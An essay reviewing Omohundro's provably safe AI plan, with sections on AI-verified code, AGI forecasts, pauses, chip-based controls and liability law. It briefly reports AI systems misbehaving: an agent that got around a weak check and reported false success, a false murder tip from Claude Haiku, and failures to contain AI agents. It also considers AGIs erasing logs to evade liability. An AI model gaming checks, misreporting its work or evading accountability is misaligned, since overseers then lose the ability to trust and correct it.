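The critic who had worked on provable security in cryptography worried about the field's continuing mistakes as well as the decades it had spent on its definitions. Cryptographers would prove a design secure, and then someone would find an error in the proof or in its definition of "secure". Omohundro's scheme deals well with errors in proofs, because a machine checks every step, but it has no comparable protection against a bad definition.

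AI-written proofs have since shown how much this matters. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a collection of security programs that AI agents wrote and verified in SPARK, a programming language built for such work. The prover confirmed 49,280 conditions. Even so, one encoder worked for only one of its parameter sets, and a key-derivation routine with its parts transposed passed every condition. Test data, trials against other real systems and people reading the specifications caught such defects. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success.

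*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of AI-written code in the proof language Lean, found a wider gap. Together, the agents it studied produced machine-certified solutions for 158 of 161 problems, but only 65 passed the audit from start to finish. So people don't have to trust the AI that writes a proof, provided they have correctly specified what it must prove. They still need testing to find out whether they have, although Omohundro considers testing inadequate against serious attackers.

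Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who turned down co-authorship of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, takes the objection further. In the comments on Omohundro and Goldhaber's plan, he argued that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and institutions around the technology. He challenged readers to write a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks unsafe outcomes without blocking legitimate research. For background, he recommended Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, which Tegmark and Omohundro also praise in their paper.

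Omohundro came closest to replying in an exchange about the Baltimore bridge that collapsed in 2024 after a container ship lost power and hit it. A commenter pointed out that a proof would help with the ship's design, but managers cut corners, builders make mistakes and crews ignore manuals. Omohundro "totally" agreed that this is true today. He expects robots to eventually do much of the physical work, with a digital model of each machine and formal rules for everything from manufacture to maintenance. That would extend the proof to more of the system, but it would also make the project far larger.

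### What had happened by late 2026

Omohundro and Goldhaber wrote in mid-2024 that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems at the level of human PhDs in about two years. That August, Omohundro gave the date as 2026 and predicted that this ability would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. The mathematical part of the forecast has come true.

Proofs about software have improved almost as quickly. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for both code and proof. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, so the choice of language may not fully explain the gaps. Tegmark, a co-author, presented the results in a November 2025 talk also called *Provably Safe AI*.

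Tegmark also reported that success at the easier task of verifying existing Dafny programs had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. This slightly overstates the change. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), at least one of several models solved 96% of the programs, while the best single model solved about 89%.

*FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that by October 2026, agents without specialised tools were solving 93 to 100 of 100 software-verification tasks in Lean. The tasks came from a benchmark of 500, and the researchers did not run the other 400. One perfect score, by Claude Opus 5, drops to 89 under a stricter rule about axioms, the statements a checker accepts without proof. A proof that adds an axiom is only as reliable as that axiom, so someone has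 to review the axioms each proof adds.

Omohundro and Goldhaber's suggestion that AI might write verified software "in an afternoon" by mid-2026 now looks realistic for small components whose specification already exists. Larger systems still require big projects. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes many Claude agents working in parallel to verify xv6, a small operating system written for teaching. They produced 1.6 million lines in the proof language Rocq. People don't need to read most of it because the proof checker verifies it, and if the agents misstate what one part of the system does, the proof of the overall theorem usually fails. This closely matches what Omohundro predicted, and it eases the specification problem by leaving fewer statements for people to judge.

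The hopeful scenario in the 2024 plan has not happened. In it, groups would adapt Meta's Llama 4 in 2025 to generate verified software, feed it their existing code and documentation, and get back secure replacements, so that the world's software flaws "rapidly disappear". Instead, in 2026 AI was finding thousands of previously unknown flaws. Tegmark said in 2025 that his team was verifying the messaging app Signal, but in July 2026 *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* still called verified software "the exception rather than the rule" and blamed the cost of writing proofs by hand. That cost is now falling fast, so if adoption stays low over the next few years, there must be another reason.

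In 2024, one commenter estimated that the whole programme would need at least five to ten years on the scale of the Manhattan Project, even with powerful AI. Omohundro replied that AIs would do most of the work. The objection then shifted to the need to persuade people to change how they work and to replace physical equipment, neither of which an AI can do by proving theorems. Omohundro said that programmers need only ask their AIs for proofs, but conceded that the human response was "the great unknown". The evidence so far supports his view that AIs would produce proofs quickly, but also his critics' view that people would be slow to use them.

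### The unpickable lock

The physical side of the plan is the subject of a bet. Omohundro and Goldhaber had proposed designing a mechanical lock and proving that nobody can pick it. Omohundro suggested separating the part that senses the key from the part that checks it, so that nothing within reach of the keyhole reveals the right pattern. Hatfield-Dodds called the lock "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet that nobody would try it or that it would fail. A co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

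Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet at the end of 2026 unless there is a formally verified lock design that covers at least a thousand different keys, and at least three working copies exist. If the locks exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one. At the bet's odds, the challenger needed about a 9% chance of winning to break even. The challenger later put the chance below 10% because no relevant physical project had started.

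Omohundro declined to bet. He said he was claiming only that such projects should happen, not that they would, and that he saw no huge barriers. Nobody has tried to build the lock. This suggests that the physical half of his programme, which needs workshops and money as well as proofs, has hardly begun, but it is not evidence that he is wrong about the barriers.

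## When does he expect AGI, and how does he want it regulated?

The time available to build secure locks and chips depends on when AGI arrives. Omohundro has often cited other people's forecasts of when that will be.

### From 2026 to 2030

In a May 2023 talk, Omohundro cited the forecasting website Metaculus, whose forecasters then expected "weak AGI" in 2026, "AGI with robots" in 2031, and superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, six months after AGI. When Tegmark and Omohundro cited the site that September, the first two dates had moved to 2027 and 2032, and superintelligence was expected a few years after AGI. These were the site's estimates, and such large changes in four months are a good reason not to rely on any one of them.

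His own view is clearer in the 2024 discussion of *Provably Safe AI*. He and Goldhaber had opened that plan with the forecasts of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher who expected human-level AI by 2027 and superhuman AI in 2028 or 2029. Omohundro called those dates plausible "for purely technological development" but thought society might change them drastically. If social upheaval led to a major war, data centres and chip factories would be likely targets, and the loss of computing power could greatly slow AI development. On StarTalk that December, he complained that companies weren't building data centres to survive an attack and suggested putting them underground, which would remove this possible cause of delay.

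In the Windfall Trust essay, Omohundro writes without any such caveat that AGI is likely by 2030. The essay belongs to a series that *Forging A New AGI Social Contract* (Cheng, 2025) announced in April 2025. It mentions Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released that July, so it dates from the second half of the year. Omohundro's evidence is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google expect AGI by 2030 and that the labs are investing enormous sums, such as $500 billion for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. He says only that the spending gives the predictions "some credibility", which seems about right, since companies that need to raise so much money have a reason to promise quick results.

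Two of Google DeepMind's founders expect something similar. In October 2026, The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported that Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, between late 2028 and late 2029. Hassabis defines AGI as having the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed testing whether an AI that knows only the science of 1911 could derive general relativity. In November, his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI", a less demanding standard, before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Omohundro's 2030 is therefore no longer especially early, but the founders' forecasts are weak confirmation because he based his date partly on what the labs were saying. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who doesn't work for a lab, told Wiblin (2026) in July that AGI could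 easily be more than a decade away.

His case does not depend heavily on the exact date. In 2024, he and Goldhaber wrote that humanity should start preparing at once if there was more than about a 10% chance that "transformative AI" would arrive by 2030, meaning AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Someone who thinks AGI is probably twenty years away could still accept that.

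### Would a pause help?

In early 2023, Omohundro signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a six-month pause in training any model more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. The labs largely ignored it, according to Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025). Omohundro wrote in 2024 that the letter had started a good discussion, but he didn't think it had slowed AI development.

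He would welcome a pause "if it were possible", but he considers it unstable because if the United States stopped, China or another country could gain an advantage by speeding up. A pause would therefore bring a short delay at best, which would have lasting value only if people used it to work out the pieces of provable safety.

One commenter replied that a pause can help even if it is unstable, because a pause by the United States alone would still leave fewer people working on AI that might kill everyone. This is a fair answer to the charge of instability, but whether a one-sided pause would make the world safer depends on how far behind the rivals are and how careful they would be in the lead. Omohundro also takes too narrow a view of how people could use the time a pause would provide. The companies in Project Glasswing used their head start with Mythos Preview to repair flaws without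 waiting for proofs.

Another commenter, the critic from cryptography, doubted that the plan could replace a pause, arguing that proving a voting system follows its rules does nothing to stop an AI from creating a bioweapon. Omohundro answered that such proofs have to come first, because nobody can fully trust a social contract until unbreakable hardware exists to carry it out. That explains the order of work, but the plan still offers no protection in the years before the hardware exists, which is the period a pause is meant to cover.

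The two ideas are more compatible than this exchange suggests. A pause is unstable mainly because no country can be sure that the others have stopped. Omohundro and Goldhaber's hopeful scenario includes treaties enforced by chips that run only approved models, and a pause could last if such chips existed.

Demand for a slowdown has grown since then. In a new statement in October 2025, the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. It also released a survey of 2,000 American adults in which 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI. According to Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for labs and countries to cooperate to "pace" frontier development. His proposal involves more outside observers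 and is much milder than a pause, but it addresses the problem of rivals continuing development.

### Models nobody can recall

A treaty between governments would not reach models that are already public. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it learned in training. The copies run without the developer's permission or servers, so the developer cannot withdraw them.

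Omohundro thinks attempts to restrict such models will fail for much the same reason as a pause, because any group anywhere can put its weights on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a language model that Meta shared only with academic researchers in 2023, whose weights leaked within a week. An anonymous hacker turned another open system into "Chaos-GPT" and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. It didn't succeed, so the example shows that people can easily change a model's purpose but not that the result is dangerous. By 2025, people had downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times.

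Omohundro has not concluded that companies should stop releasing open models. He and Goldhaber reported the view of Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that open models serve defenders better than trying to keep the models from attackers. They expected wider access to bring both new attacks and new protection. One commenter dismissed Zuckerberg's argument as insincere and noted that Llama's licence isn't truly open source.

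Omohundro wants controls on AI hardware. On StarTalk he said that the largest AIs need chips such as Nvidia's H100, at about $30,000 each, and that companies were discussing data centres costing a trillion dollars. Few organisations can afford that, so a regulator would have few to watch. *Keep the Future Human*, a proposal for governing advanced AI, also contrasts AI hardware with software, which spreads easily and costs almost nothing to copy.

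Tegmark and Omohundro model their proposal on drug regulation. A pharmaceutical company has to convince the American regulator, the FDA, that a drug is safe before selling it. AI developers would likewise have to meet safety standards, but the chips would enforce them. The law would require every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware to build chips that run only programs with a proof that they meet the standards.

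They also suggest simpler controls. A program could have an expiry date, or a chip could check its location and work only in permitted places. They credit the physicist Anthony Aguirre with the idea of "throttled AI", which would need a steady supply of digital tokens to keep running. A regulator would issue tokens to an approved project, which would pass them on to its chips. If each token lasted a day, the regulator could stop the whole project within a day by issuing no more. They compare this to bacteria that scientists breed to need a rare chemical, so any bacteria that escape the laboratory die.

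These controls suit giant training runs much better than models already in circulation. Omohundro warned in 2025 that labs were also building capable small models that run on phones, which governments would find harder to regulate. Chips without controls will stay in use for years, and he admits that China obtained restricted chips despite the American embargo. Perhaps for this reason, his proposals shifted focus between 2023 and 2025. In the paper with Tegmark, he proposed preventing uncertified programs from running. In the Windfall Trust essay, he accepts that people with untracked computers will run whatever they like, and argues that harm mostly comes from what a model does in the world. He would therefore put the checks on the systems a model acts through, such as email services, drones and networks. This is more realistic, but it requires securing far more than a few chip factories.

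### Why he thinks liability will fail

In the essay, Omohundro argues that AI companies' duty to their shareholders will lead them to put profit ahead of preventing harm unless they are regulated enough. Liability law gives them a reason to be careful, because victims can sue. He considers it "problematic but workable" for today's AI.

Liability law stops working if victims can't find out whom to sue. Suppose someone downloads an open model, retrains it to write fraudulent emails and runs it on a hacked computer. The victims have the emails but don't know who is responsible. A more capable AI might also break into the computer that keeps the logs and erase them, or make the attack look like someone else's. Omohundro adds that AGIs will act strategically to get around liability laws, though he says little about how.

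His first answer is the provenance record, a tamper-resistant history of where a model or piece of content came from and how people changed it. A cloud company could compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, for each model on its servers and put it in a signed record. Before running the model, another company would recompute the hash and check that it matches the record. Sony already makes cameras that sign photographs so that later changes can be detected. Social media sites and email providers could refuse AI content without a record, and drone makers could refuse to let an AI without one control their drones.

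But a record covers only the file it is attached to. If the fraudster strips the record and passes the text off as his own, the email provider has to detect that a machine wrote it, and Omohundro expected fakers to win out over detectors. A provider that wanted to be sure would therefore have to require records for everything, including messages that people write themselves. Omohundro accepts that nobody can police the whole open internet and speaks of a "provenance-tracked" part of it. Even there, he points out, a record mostly helps to assign blame after the harm.

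Omohundro relies on two essays by the policy writer Dean Ball for the current state of liability law, though the two men have different concerns. Omohundro fears that courts won't find who is responsible for a harm, while Ball thinks they often punish the wrong party. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, Ball describes how American judges in the mid-twentieth century began to hold manufacturers liable for harm from their products even if they had been careful. The reformers hoped for a "race to the top" on safety. Instead, Ball argues, juries had to settle scientific questions, and lawyers went after whoever had the most money. He gives the example of a San Francisco jury that awarded a groundskeeper with cancer $289 million from the maker of the weedkiller Roundup, even though the Environmental Protection Agency considered the product an unlikely cause of cancer.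 The award was later cut to $21 million.

Other legal writers still see a use for liability but disagree about what kind. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite, where the law makes people pay for damage however careful they were. Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, prefers negligence, under which developers are liable only if they failed to take reasonable care, because it is flexible enough for models with so many uses. Omohundro's objection applies to both, since the victim has to identify a defendant under either rule.

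Ball also gives a reason why liability might fail even when everyone knows who is responsible. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he writes that it only weakly deters catastrophes, because the possible costs are so extreme that managers tend to avoid thinking about them. This seems a stronger objection than Omohundro's for the biggest labs, which could hardly stay anonymous. Ball suggests that AIs negotiate a contract for each commercial use, setting out who pays for what, in exchange for protection from lawsuits. That sounds close to Omohundro's contracts, but Ball says his own scheme probably wouldn't cover catastrophic risks, which are the ones Omohundro most wants to prevent. One of Ball's readers also pointed out that injured bystanders have no contract with anybody.

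### What the law now requires

Omohundro writes that today's approach to regulating AI focuses on liability, but that description was already doubtful in 2025. Ball explains that software companies had long avoided most lawsuits, partly by disclaiming responsibility in their terms of use. The European Union had dropped a plan for a separate AI liability law but kept its AI Act, which imposes duties directly. The description fits the American debate better, since California's SB 1047, which Ball calls a liability bill, nearly became law in 2024.

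California later passed SB 53 instead, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers, according to a November 2026 article in The Paypers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will also be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in July 2026.

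The EU's AI Act likewise requires companies to report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the most authoritative interpretations of this duty are in official guidelines and a voluntary code of practice, neither of which binds companies or courts. The European Commission plans to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code.

None of these laws relies mainly on lawsuits by victims, so Omohundro's picture of regulation is no longer accurate. People can still sue, but legislators have chosen disclosure, audits and direct duties. An article in Lawfare similarly treats liability as useful but secondary to regulation by a public agency.

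His worry about hidden culprits still applies after the change, though. The New York law covers companies with large revenues, not an anonymous person retraining an open model. Reporting also depends on the company noticing what its AI has done. Claude Haiku's false murder tip reached the Philadelphia police site in July, and Anthropic reported it in October. After that year's failures to contain AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI called for mandatory reporting backed by the power to investigate, because companies' voluntary reports had proved insufficient. That would strengthen the present approach, but it would still act on the company after an incident, while Omohundro wants to stop the machine beforehand.

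### People write the rules, machines enforce them

Many official proposals rely on keeping "humans in the loop" to approve what an AI does. Omohundro objects that these people could be manipulated or blackmailed, and that people think too slowly and take in too little information to control a complex AGI. He proposes "Humans-Define-the-Loop" instead, in which people decide the rules in advance and provable contracts block any action that lacks a proof of compliance.

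The idea grew out of "smart contracts", which the computer scientist Nick Szabo described in 1997 as agreements that hardware or software would enforce instead of the law. On the Ethereum blockchain, a smart contract is a program that transfers cryptocurrency when certain conditions hold. Omohundro suggested in 2014 that such contracts could also make AI systems obey regulations. But a smart contract has to spell out what to do in every situation, whereas a provable contract sets only the limits and lets the AI choose any action within them.

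Tegmark and Omohundro say that society would agree on the standards for those limits, and Omohundro later suggested that bodies such as NIST could write common security contracts for many users to share. "Metacontracts" would control how people change the rules, for example by fixing a voting procedure. A proof can guarantee that the vote followed the procedure, but not that the voters understood what they were approving. Omohundro's description of the present on StarTalk was less democratic. He said that the leading companies were making the decisions because they understood the technology, and that defence and intelligence agencies were beginning to join them.

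Many legal rules are also vague on purpose. "Reasonable care" lets a court judge a situation that no legislator foresaw, whereas the terms of a contract built into hardware must be set in advance. A drone that provably cannot enter a restricted area cannot deliver medicine there after an earthquake unless someone thought of that exception. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that society can begin with goals that are easy to state, especially in cybersecurity. That is sensible, but it leaves much of the law to courts and regulators for the foreseeable future.

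Omohundro's objection to a pause also applies to locked chips. If one country requires them and its rivals do not, the rivals gain an advantage. *Keep the Future Human* offers a more detailed answer than he does. It proposes that the United States, China and any other country that can make advanced chips sign an agreement binding their manufacturers to common requirements, and that a new agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency oversee the training and running of AI. Such an agreement is at least conceivable because so few countries can make these chips, but it would still need political cooperation, and Omohundro doubts a pause because that cooperation is missing.

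If governments did agree, they would hold a great deal of power. A proof shows that a machine followed its rule, whatever the rule is. The same hardware would let a regulator withhold tokens to stop a reckless training run or to shut down the opposition's AI systems before an election. Tegmark and Omohundro see part of this danger, warning that technical safety work won't be enough if the first company to build superintelligence can capture its national government.

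Their tools could limit the abuse. A metacontract might require several independent bodies to agree before anyone cuts off the tokens. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a system complied without revealing its private data, could let inspectors enforce limits. But these protections have to be built in from the start, and the people they restrain would have to accept them.

In 2020, Omohundro was suspicious of this kind of central control. He wrote that gatekeepers were trying to take charge of fact-checking, and he wanted each person's AI to choose which sources to trust. Under the 2025 scheme, platforms would decide which provenance records to accept.
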